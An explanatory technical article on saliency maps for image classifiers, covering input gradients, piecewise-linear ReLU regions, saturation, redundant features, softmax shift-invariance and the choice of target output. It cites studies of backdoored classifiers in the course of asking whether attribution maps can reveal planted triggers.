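# Saliency maps as evidence of the features an image classifier has learned, and their dependence on the input

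## What a saliency map measures and why it is read as a sign of learned features

A saliency map is an array of scores for how much each pixel or region of an image matters to one output of a neural network. Displayed as a heatmap over a photograph, the map for the output "greyhound" might be bright on the dog's head and dark on the wall behind it. (Vision scientists use the same term for something else, a map of where people's eyes go first.) Some researchers make saliency maps to explain a single decision. Others use them as a proxy for what the network has learned in general, such as whether it recognises birds by their shape or by the blue sky around them.

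An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class scores. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels amounts to 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network runs these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, whose weights come from training, and returns one score per class, called a logit. A final function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

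$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. For example, three classes with logits 5, 3 and 1 get probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A saliency map explains a single number, called its target output, and the simplest choice is the logit of one class.

The most basic map comes from the input gradient, which is the derivative of the target output with respect to each pixel value, taken at one image. In words: raise one pixel value by a tiny amount, leave all the others alone, and record how much the logit moves per unit of change. In symbols, at an image $x_0$, the gradient for pixel value $i$ is

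$$g_i = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x = x_0}$$

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* explains that a positive $g_i$ means a higher pixel value would raise the logit, and a larger absolute value means a stronger effect. Backpropagation, which is also used to adjust weights in training, computes all 150,528 derivatives in a single backward pass, without changing the pixels one at a time.

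### The linear model behind the map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought this map to large image classifiers. They credit a similar technique to earlier work on Bayesian classification. Their argument starts from a model far simpler than a neural network, in which the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pixels of the image $I$:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

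In a linear model, the size of each weight in $w_c$ gives the importance of its pixel to the score for class $c$. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates its class score as $S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$, where $w$, the gradient of the score with respect to the input at $I_0$, takes the place of the weights. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of this gradient and keep the largest of the three colour channels to get one value per pixel.

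The analogy holds only in part. A linear model has one $w_c$ for all images, and it contains everything the model learned about the class. In a deep network, $w$ is specific to $I_0$ and generally changes with the image. Also, a weight measures how sensitive the output is to an input, not how much that input contributes to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who debug linear models usually inspect the product of weight and input value. They add that a network's output can level off, so that the gradient is zero at an input the output depends on.

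Simonyan and colleagues made a fairly modest claim for the map. They wanted to find the "spatial support" of a class in a given image, meaning where the evidence for the class lies, and they tested the map by using it to locate objects. They took the highest-scoring pixels, grew them into a region by colour similarity, and drew a box around the result. They included the colour step because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this method had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network was trained only on class labels, without object positions. The maps therefore contain information about location, but the test cannot show which properties of the object the network uses.

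In the same paper, Simonyan and colleagues use a different method to show what a network has learned about a class in general. They start from a blank picture and adjust it to raise the class's logit, producing an image that is, in their words, "not specific to any particular image". Many later papers have used saliency maps for this purpose instead.

### Three meanings of "feature"

Saliency maps are probably read as a sign of learned features partly because of the word "feature". In statistics a feature is any input variable, so *Saliency Maps* describes pixels as input features and the scoring of pixels as feature attribution. For a model that predicts illness from age and heart rate, a score for each input is close to an explanation. But pixels mean little on their own, as Bau (2024) observes in *Salience Maps*.

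A feature can also be a pattern in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ from images to real numbers, for instance one that measures how "furry" an image is. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and $f$ scaled to mean zero and variance one, they call $f$ useful to degree $\rho$ if it correlates with the label at least that strongly on average:

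$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

The definition does not require that people can see the pattern, and their best-known experiment shows that people often cannot. They altered training images imperceptibly so that an ordinary classifier assigned each one to a wrong class, then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looked mislabelled, yet a new network trained on it still reached good accuracy on unaltered test images. Ordinary photographs must therefore contain patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice. A heatmap marks only a location, so the reader has to name the pattern there and will nearly always name a visible one. Some things that change a logit are also not patterns in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "data features" from what it terms adversarial bugs, which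 are blind spots in one particular set of weights, and an input gradient responds to both.

Researchers who study the inside of networks also use "feature" to mean a part of the network itself. This may be a single neuron, a direction in activation space (the space whose axes are the neurons of a layer) or a component of a circuit, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Single neurons have become a less popular choice because many respond to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, and says that strengthening or suppressing it should change the behaviour tied to the concept. A precise definition has proved hard to find, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considers three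 candidates without settling on one.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow the distinction between the vehicle of a representation and its content from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the neuron or direction, and the content is what it stands for, such as a curve or fur. The question of what a classifier relies on is about content, so a learned feature here means a pattern in the data that the trained network responds to and uses for its output.

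A saliency map scores pixels, and the learned feature has to be inferred from the scores. How much the inference can miss is visible from the formula for a classifier that adds up its features with weights $a_f$:

$$S_c(x) = b + \sum_f a_f\, f(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla S_c(x) = \sum_f a_f\, \nabla f(x)$$

For an ordinary deep classifier this is exact if the $f$'s are the activations of the last hidden layer, which is also how Ilyas and colleagues identify a network's learned features in practice. The map shows only the total over all features, usually without its sign. For two neighbouring pixels with values $p$ and $q$, a classifier that uses $p - q$ detects an edge between them and has gradient $(1, -1)$, while one that uses $p + q$ detects brightness and has gradient $(1, 1)$. Without the signs, both maps are $(1, 1)$, even though the features are different.

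### The case for the proxy

Even so, saliency maps are useful, first because they are easier to compare across networks than weights or neurons are. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function, so comparing two networks weight by weight is close to meaningless. Comparing them neuron by neuron requires matching the neurons first, and a good match may not exist. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared several independently trained networks and found that some features recurred reliably while others did not. Groups of neurons spanned subspaces common to several networks, but the individual neurons did not correspond. Between networks of different architectures, even the layers lack obvious counterparts. Saliency maps avoid these problems because two networks given the same photograph produce maps on the same grid of pixels,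 so each score in one map can be compared with the score at the same pixel in the other.

The gradient also has a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, which means that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs get identical attributions, however differently they are built. A derivative is defined as a limit of ratios between changes in output and changes in input, so it depends only on the function the network computes. If two networks produce different gradient maps for the same image, they therefore compute different functions. Some other attribution methods lack implementation invariance.

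One can go further. The fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the straight line between two images $x'$ and $x$, gives

$$S_c(x) - S_c(x') = \int_0^1 \nabla S_c\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big) \cdot (x - x')\, dt$$

The gradients of a class logit at every input determine that logit up to a constant. Wang, Siskind and Wang (2024), in *Great Minds Think Alike*, justify their study of saliency maps by calling this field of gradients "decisive" for a model's mathematical nature. They trained 100 networks from different random seeds at each of several widths and averaged the networks' gradient directions at each test image. Within an architecture, the averages for different widths and depths pointed in nearly the same direction. Part of a saliency map therefore seems to depend on the architecture and the task rather than on the particular training run.

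*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) also provides experimental support. The team built images out of four blocks, one from each of four standard datasets, such that every block by itself predicted the label. To learn which block a classifier used, they tested it on images where only one block still carried the label. In every run, ordinary training produced classifiers that used the handwritten digit and performed at chance on the other three blocks. The team then trained sets of classifiers with a penalty on pairs whose input gradients pointed the same way. With this penalty, the sets learned predictive patterns that ordinary training had ignored. This is the best evidence here that gradients track features, but it does not show that any two networks with different maps, trained without such a penalty, rely on different features.

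The mathematical argument assumes exact equality at every point, but researchers compute maps on only a few hundred images, and two trained networks are never exactly equal. Functions with nearly equal outputs can have very different gradients. For example, adding $0.01 \sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by as much as 10. Real networks may well contain such ripples because, as *Saliency Maps* notes, training does not encourage smooth gradients. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists the cosine similarity of saliency maps among its measures for comparing networks, and describes the idea that similar models have similar gradients as a core assumption of such measures. If the assumption holds, different maps imply different models. The converse, that similar maps imply the same learned features, would need a separate argument, and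 the two-pixel example counts against it.

Researchers do use saliency maps to infer whether networks have learned similar or different features. Kobs, Steininger and colleagues (2022), in *Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?*, compared networks trained with different losses, the quantities that training minimises. These networks place images of the same class near each other in a 128-dimensional space, and the maps measured how sensitive an image's position, relative to that of a black image, was to changes in the image. On product photographs, maps from networks with the same broad type of loss had an average correlation of 0.57 to 0.69, compared with 0.43 to 0.55 for networks with different types. Kobs and colleagues took this gap as a sign that the two types of loss lead to different learned features. On bird photographs, the average was 0.90 both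 within and across types. Maps from a network with general-purpose pretrained weights and a random last layer, not trained on the bird task, also had a correlation of 0.87 with those from the trained networks. Kobs and colleagues interpreted this as similarity in the extracted features, but it could as easily come from the photographs themselves or from a shared starting point in pretraining, and we cannot tell which from the correlation alone.

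Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, adapted several pretrained vision networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. Several predicted the ratings well, reaching about 80% of the ceiling set by noise in the ratings. Among the high-performing networks that tracked authenticity and not just image quality, an architecture's saliency maps typically changed little when it was retrained with a new random seed, but maps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly. These architectures may use different cues, or they may use much the same cues and produce different maps for other reasons.

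People usually use saliency maps to learn what one classifier relies on, or whether two classifiers rely on the same things. Answering either question requires choosing a target output, an attribution method and a set of images, then running controls to check that the maps depend on training and that the highlighted pixels affect the output. Comparing two classifiers also requires deciding how to measure agreement between their maps and how much disagreement to expect from retraining alone.

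## Why the map changes with the image

A saliency map depends on the network $f$, the target output $c$ and the image $x$, so the full way to write one is

$$S(f, c, x)$$

with the attribution method as the rule $S$. For the input gradient, $S(f, c, x) = \nabla_x f_c(x)$, where $f_c$ is the logit of class $c$ (written $S_c$ in the earlier formulas). Someone who treats a map as a description of the network has dropped $x$ from this expression. Whether that matters depends on the kind of model.

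For a linear model, the saliency map of a single image can be read as evidence of what the model has learned, because the map is the weight vector $w_c$ whatever the image (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019, *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*). A photograph of a greyhound and a plain black square give the same map.

### Networks that are linear in pieces

Many image classifiers are ReLU networks. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, $z$, and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The unit is on and outputs $z$ if $z$ is positive, and is off and outputs 0 if $z$ is negative. The network is nonlinear only because units switch between these two states.

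Now take one image and write down a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. This list is the activation pattern. As long as the pattern stays fixed, each layer computes weighted sums and multiplies each of them by 1 or 0, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. The whole network therefore reduces to one linear function. With two hidden layers,

$$f_c(x) = w_c^T D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1\, x + b, \qquad \nabla_x f_c(x) = W_1^T D_1 W_2^T D_2\, w_c$$

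where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weight matrices of the hidden layers, $w_c$ holds the output weights for class $c$, $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal matrices containing the ones and zeros of the pattern, and $b$ collects the contributions of all the biases. The image appears in the gradient only through $D_1$ and $D_2$.

All the images that share a pattern form a region of input space, and *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that these regions cover the space without overlapping. The gradient is constant inside a region, so all images there have the same gradient map. At a boundary, at least one unit switches, which flips an entry of $D_1$ or $D_2$ between 0 and 1. This changes the gradient for all but a vanishingly small set of weights, according to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024). The logit doesn't jump, because a unit's output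 is 0 when it switches. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, describe the prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant. A tiny step across a boundary can therefore change the map abruptly while barely changing the prediction.

A pixel's score can even change sign from one image to another. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) uses the example of XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. One ReLU network that computes it is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which has three regions. At $(0.2, 0.3)$ only the first unit is on and the gradient is $(1, 1)$. At $(0.8, 0.9)$ both are on and the gradient is $(-1, -1)$, so brightening the first pixel raises the output in the first image and lowers it in the second.

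A network with $N$ hidden units has $2^N$ possible patterns, though some may never occur for any input. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) located the regions of small networks with two inputs by running a grid of points through each network and grouping the points by pattern. Of four networks trained in different ways on the same toy data, the ordinary supervised classifier had the most regions. A classifier for photographs often has millions of ReLU outputs per image, so two different photographs almost certainly lie in different regions. Networks with smooth activation functions have no sharp boundaries between regions, but their gradients still vary from image to image.

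Some attribution methods give different maps even for two images in the same region. Integrated gradients, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the image and multiplies each average by the change in that pixel. Srinivas and Fleuret apply it to a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are greater than 1. With $(0,0)$ as the baseline, the scores are $(2.5, 3.5)$ at the point $(1.5, 1.5)$, $(4, 4)$ at $(2, 2)$ and $(10, 6)$ at $(4, 4)$. The ranking of the two inputs reverses, although the gradient is $(3, 1)$ at all three points. Srinivas and Fleuret consider this counter-intuitive, but one could reply that integrated gradients measures how the output built up from the baseline, and the route from the baseline differs between the points. Srinivas and Fleuret also prove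 that, in general, no saliency map can both depend only on the linear function of the current region and account fully for the output. Choosing another method therefore doesn't remove the dependence on the image, and may add to it.

### Two functions that share a map

The smallest useful example has two pixels. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of a spot on a bird's head and $x_2$ the brightness of a spot on its wing, and compare

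$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2, \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = x_1$$

The function $f$ outputs the brightness of the brighter spot, while $g$ depends only on the head. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) gives a ReLU network of size 4 that computes $f$ exactly. When $x_1 > x_2$, the ReLU in the formula is on, the two $x_2$ terms cancel, and $f = x_1$. When $x_1 < x_2$, the ReLU is off and $f = x_2$.

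| Image $(x_1, x_2)$ | $f$ | Gradient of $f$ | $g$ | Gradient of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 1)$ | 3 | $(1, 0)$ | 3 | $(1, 0)$ |
| $(1, 3)$ | 3 | $(0, 1)$ | 1 | $(1, 0)$ |

Someone who sees only the map of $f$ at $(3, 1)$ would wrongly conclude that the wing is irrelevant to it. So a single map can leave out a feature that the network uses. Comparing maps can also mislead, because the maps of $f$ and $g$ are identical for every image in which the head is brighter than the wing, including $(3, 1)$. Even a thousand maps of such images would not reveal that the two networks use different features. Accuracy on those images would not reveal it either, because the outputs are also identical.

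The map at $(3, 1)$ also doesn't show that another region is nearby. The output of $f$ starts to depend on the wing once $x_2$ passes 3, but the gradient is $(1, 0)$ whether $x_2$ is 1 or 2.9. Srinivas and Fleuret explain a related gap by counting parameters. A linear function of $D$ pixels has $D + 1$ parameters, but a map has only $D$ scores, so it must omit something, and the gradient omits the bias. In a deep network every unit has its own bias, and these biases help determine where the boundaries lie.

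Larger changes to the image can reveal more, because they can cross a boundary. Setting $x_1$ to 0 at $(3, 1)$ lowers $f$ from 3 to 1 and $g$ from 3 to 0, which distinguishes the two functions. Setting $x_2$ to 0 changes neither, so a map made by blacking out one pixel at a time would still give the wing a score of zero for both.

### Why a feature that the network uses may not show

**Absence.** A feature may not be in the image. Planted triggers, also called trojans or backdoors, are the clearest case, because the experimenter knows that the network uses the feature. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier after tampering with a small share of the training images. For one trigger, they pasted a smiley emoji into some images and labelled them "bullfrog". Adding the emoji to a new photograph then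 made the network classify it as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. The network contained 12 triggers of this general kind, yet its accuracy on clean images had dropped by only 2.9 percentage points.

An idealised version of such a network shows why maps on clean images reveal nothing. Suppose the bullfrog logit is

$$f_c(x) = h(x) + a\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(m(x) - t\big)$$

where $h$ is the logit of a normal network, $m(x)$ measures how closely some part of the image matches the emoji, $t$ is a threshold and $a$ is a large number. On any image with $m(x) < t$, the emoji detector is off and passes back no gradient. The map is then exactly that of the normal network, even for the bullfrog output. Real networks are less tidy, and traces of the trigger could leak into clean maps. But no heatmap over a clean photograph can highlight an emoji that isn't there. Casper and colleagues make the same point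 about every method that relies on a dataset: it can describe a network's behaviour only on features that the dataset contains.

Adding the trigger to an image can change the map a great deal. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, compared attribution maps for 100 pairs of images with and without a trigger. In the network with the backdoor, most of the change was in the map for the class the attacker had chosen. The maps for that class differed by 8.52% on average, compared with 0.12% in a normal network. The maps for the image's original class differed by 0.63% and 0.08%, respectively.

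Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a more realistic case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's tag to every pre-puberty training image. The networks relied heavily on the tag, and adding it to an image from another class changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" at least 85% of the time. They then compared gradient maps from these networks with maps from normal networks, both on X-rays without the tag. The average structural similarity, a measure on which identical images score 1, was 0.37. For guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, it was 0.75.

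Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such maps would not alert a user to the network's reliance on the tag. This seems right for guided backpropagation but is less obvious for the plain gradient, where the maps did differ: their similarity of 0.37 is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. But the difference can't point to the tag, which is not in the image, and two normal networks trained separately might differ as much. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps on images that contain the suspected feature, for the class associated with it. This requires the user to suspect a feature already, and it isn't sufficient. On tagged X-rays, gradient maps from the tag-reliant networks had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, but maps from normal networks reached 0.56.

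**Saturation.** A feature may be present but have no further effect because the output has levelled off. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats a one-pixel example from Sundararajan and colleagues, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the output depends only on that pixel. In an image classifier, a dog's ear might be so clear that making it slightly clearer or fainter doesn't change the output.

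Saturation is common in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled the brightness of images from black up to normal and fed them to the Inception classifier. Most of the change in the output came while the images were still quite dark, after which the output flattened. The intermediate layers saturated too, so the softmax, which squeezes every probability into the range from 0 to 1, was not the only cause. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) split the same kind of path into its unsaturated and saturated parts and made a map from the gradients in each. Although both maps came from the same photograph, they had a low cosine similarity, meaning that they pointed in rather different directions, and the map from the saturated part looked noisier. An ordinary gradient map uses only the gradient at full brightness, where the network is often saturated.

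**Domination.** A second feature may be strong enough to determine the output alone. The wing in $f$ is dominated in this way at $(3, 1)$. Max-pooling layers, which many image classifiers contain, work the same way. They keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and under the backpropagation rules that Simonyan and colleagues set out, only that largest input receives any gradient. If four neighbouring units have activations of 0.90, 0.85, 0.10 and 0, the unit at 0.85 receives no gradient through this layer, even though it would have received it if the first had been slightly weaker. The pixels that feed into that unit may still get a score through other paths in the network.

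When two features are equally strong, removing either one has no effect. At $(3, 3)$, blacking out either $x_1$ or $x_2$ leaves $f$ at 3. A map made by removing one pixel at a time is therefore $(0, 0)$, although the output would fall to 0 if both were blacked out. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested attribution methods on images with two patches, either of which was enough to produce the same output. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, tended to highlight only one patch. A method that highlights both isn't necessarily better, because some methods also highlight patches that have no effect.

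Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for such redundancy in ordinary photographs. They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence when everything else was blurred or blacked out. In one photograph of a goldfinch, any one of three different regions was enough for the network to classify the bird confidently, but two standard saliency maps did not show this. For about 80% of the images, 10 patches or fewer were enough to keep that 90%.

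It is harder to say how often an image has several such regions. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.56 to 1.87 non-overlapping regions per image, depending on the search method. But in their breakdown by image, only 11% to 18% of images have two or more, which is too few to produce those averages. Even if the lower figures are right, the network could have classified at least one photograph in ten from a part of the image that a map may leave dark.

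### The case for a local explanation

A map need not stay the same from image to image. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. The paper required an explanation to be accurate near that input, and warned that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity". It also separated trusting a prediction from trusting a model, and proposed showing users a selection of explained predictions to help them decide whether to trust the model. A doctor who asks why a network classified one X-ray as showing a fracture wants an explanation for that X-ray. Likewise, $(1, 0)$ correctly describes $f$ near $(3, 1)$, where small changes to the wing have no effect. A score of $(0.5, 0.5)$ at every point might summarise $f$ better overall, but it would be wrong about each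 individual decision.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, turn this idea into a principle. A Rashomon set is a set of models that perform about equally well on a task but may work differently inside. Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for judging the explanations of such models:

- Local contextualization: an explanation should depend on the datapoint, because "Model behavior is not always identical across the data distribution."
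- Model relativism: an explanation should depend on the model, so that if two models make similar predictions by different mechanisms, their explanations bring out the difference.
- On-manifold evaluation: an explanation for a realistic input should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic ones. (The "manifold" is the set of inputs that resemble real data.)

They developed the principles for tables of data such as medical records, but the principles also apply to images. The first justifies maps that change with the image. The other two can conflict. Suppose that in every realistic image the head is brighter than the wing. Then $f$ and $g$ behave identically on all realistic images, so on-manifold evaluation requires identical maps, even though they are different functions. If photographs with pasted emojis count as unrealistic, then a clean map that shows no sign of the emoji is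 also correct by this standard. But an auditor looking for planted triggers cares about the inputs that the third principle excludes. The gradient fits that principle poorly, because it measures the effect of changing single pixels in ways that rarely occur in real photographs.

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, are less willing to accept the defence. They object that an interpretation valid for a single image is too restrictive when the goal is to interpret the model. They instead accumulate gradients over many images to produce one picture per class. They tested this on three classifiers with planted triggers. One classifier labelled any image containing a Nike logo as "castle". The pictures for the false target classes contained visible traces of the triggers. This is encouraging, although three networks with visible triggers are a small test. I think the dispute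 is mostly about purpose, because their objection applies to using a map to describe the whole network, which Ribeiro and colleagues did not recommend either.

The error, then, comes from generalizing from one image to the model, though some of these generalizations are valid. If the gradient at a pixel is nonzero in even one image, the network's output depends on that pixel for at least some inputs, so the single point $(1, 3)$ proves that $f$ uses the wing. A zero gradient doesn't prove that the network ignores a pixel, so no number of images with a brighter head could show that $f$ ignores the wing.

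### What else a map depends on

In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) describe a saliency map as depending on the saliency method, the input image and the trained network, which is $f$ in $S(f, c, x)$. The network depends in turn on the architecture, the training scheme, the random initial weights and the dataset. They write it as $f_{T(\theta_0, D)}$, where $\theta_0$ is the initial weights, $D$ is the dataset and $T$ is the training process that produces the final weights. Both $\theta_0$ and $T$ involve chance, since training also shuffles the data at random, and Woerl and colleagues found that this randomness alone can change maps considerably.

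They call an influence intrinsic if it belongs to the phenomenon under study and extrinsic if it does not. They want to use networks to learn about the world, for instance which features of a tissue sample predict how a patient will respond to treatment. For that purpose the initial weights are extrinsic, because they have nothing to do with tissue. But someone auditing a particular classifier would lose part of the answer by averaging out the influence of its initial weights, because those weights helped shape that classifier. Someone comparing two training methods needs to separate the effect of the method from chance.

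The diagram has no separate entry for the target output $c$, although the *TrojanZoo* measurements show how much it can matter. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers, in the first item of their reporting checklist, to state the model, the exact output they are explaining, the input, and whether the scores describe one input or combine several.

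## Choosing the output neuron and the attribution method

For the class "greyhound", a saliency map can be computed for the probability, the logit, or the difference between the greyhound logit and that of another class. These can give different maps for the same photograph. The attribution method requires further choices, such as which value represents an absent pixel. A poor choice can produce different maps for two networks that classify identically, or similar maps for two that classify differently.

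### Probability, logit or logit difference

The probability seems the natural target because it is the number that people read. But its gradient fades as the network becomes confident. With two classes, softmax reduces to $p = 1/(1 + e^{-d})$, where $d = S_1 - S_2$ is the difference between the logits. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $d$ is $e^{-d}/(1+e^{-d})^2$, which equals $p(1-p)$, so the chain rule gives

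$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla(S_1 - S_2)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. It is the same for every pixel, so rescaling a single map removes it. But averaging raw maps over many images gives an image with $p = 0.5$ about 25 times the weight of one with $p = 0.99$. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p$ rounds to exactly 1 once $d$ passes about 17, so the computed factor is zero.

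Taking the logarithm of the probability helps only a little, since the gradient is still scaled by a factor of $1 - p$, which is 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. This gradient is also the negative of the gradient of the usual training loss. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) warn that noise from training can easily dominate it for images the model classifies confidently.

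A single logit doesn't fade, but it has a worse problem, which is the main subject of the same paper. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^g\, e^{S_c}}{e^g \sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

Softmax is shift-invariant, so adding any function $g$ of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Take a classifier with two pixels and logits $(x_1, 0)$. Adding $g = 5x_2$ to both gives $(x_1 + 5x_2,\ 5x_2)$. The two classifiers assign the same probabilities to every image, but the gradient of the first logit changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 5)$. The second pixel now looks five times as important as the first, although it has no effect on the classification. The difference between the logits is $x_1$ in both cases, so its gradient stays $(1, 0)$.

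Adding $x_2 - x_1$ instead gives the logits $(x_2,\ x_2 - x_1)$. The map of the first logit is then $(0, 1)$, so it marks only the pixel that doesn't affect the probabilities. A suitable $g$ can turn one logit into any function. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered a standard network in a similar way, and its logit heatmaps moved to the upper left corner while its probabilities stayed the same.

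Two networks may therefore be the same classifier even if their gradient maps of a logit differ, and they may classify quite differently even if their maps of one logit are identical.

With many classes, the remedy is to subtract the mean of all $C$ logits:

$$\tilde{S}_c = S_c - \frac{1}{C}\sum_k S_k = \log P_c - \frac{1}{C}\sum_k \log P_k$$

Centring turns logits of 5, 3 and 1 into 2, 0 and −2, and adding 10 to each logit first doesn't change the result. The expression on the right shows that the centred logit depends only on the probabilities. So if two networks have different gradients of $\tilde{S}_c$ at an image, their probabilities must differ somewhere nearby. The difference may still be tiny, because the centred logit can still have small, steep fluctuations.

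The probability also has a many-class version. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive its gradient, which one can rearrange as

$$\nabla P_c = P_c(1 - P_c)\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_{s \neq c} \alpha_s \nabla S_s\Big), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{P_s}{1 - P_c}$$

In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang call the part in large brackets the weighted contrast. It compares class $c$ with the other classes, giving the most weight to the most likely ones. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, the weights of the two classes compared with the first are 0.88 and 0.12. The weighted contrast is also the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c}$, so the map for the log-odds is the same as the map for the probability, except that it doesn't fade.

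| Target output | Unchanged if $g$ is added to all logits? | Gradient fades with confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit $S_c$ | No | No |
| Probability $P_c$ | Yes | Yes, by $P_c(1-P_c)$ |
| Log-probability $\log P_c$ | Yes | Yes, by $1-P_c$ |
| Difference $S_c - S_r$ from a named rival $r$ | Yes | No |
| Centred logit $\tilde{S}_c$ | Yes | No |
| Log-odds of $c$ | Yes | No |

### How much the target matters in ordinary networks

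Much of the evidence on this comes from Grad-CAM, a method that explains the output through a hidden layer. A convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids called channels, $A^k$, each of which records how strongly one pattern is present at each position. For a target output $F$, Grad-CAM computes

$$\text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_k A^k\Big), \qquad a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

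where $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. The weight $a_k$ is the average effect of channel $k$ on the output, and the ReLU discards evidence against the class. The user chooses the layer, usually a late one, and software stretches the result over the photograph.

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, made Grad-CAM maps of 5,000 ImageNet images for four pretrained networks and rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. Subtracting the mean of the other logits from the target logit barely changed the maps, with a mean squared difference below 0.001 in every network. With $C$ classes, the result of this subtraction is the centred logit times $C/(C-1)$, so it gives the same map as the centred logit after rescaling. Subtracting the highest rival logit instead gave mean squared differences of 0.03 to 0.09. A value of 0.085 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.29 per pixel.

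The mean logit probably matters so little because plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the last layer's class weights. In that layer, $S_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $h$ holds the activations of the last hidden layer. The loss gradient for the weights $w_c$ is $(P_c - t_c)\,h$, where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both $P_c$ and $t_c$ sum to 1 over the classes, so these gradients sum to zero. The sum of the $w_c$ therefore keeps its random initial value, unless weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it. Centring is an easy precaution for ordinary networks, and more important for a network with an unusual last layer or training history.

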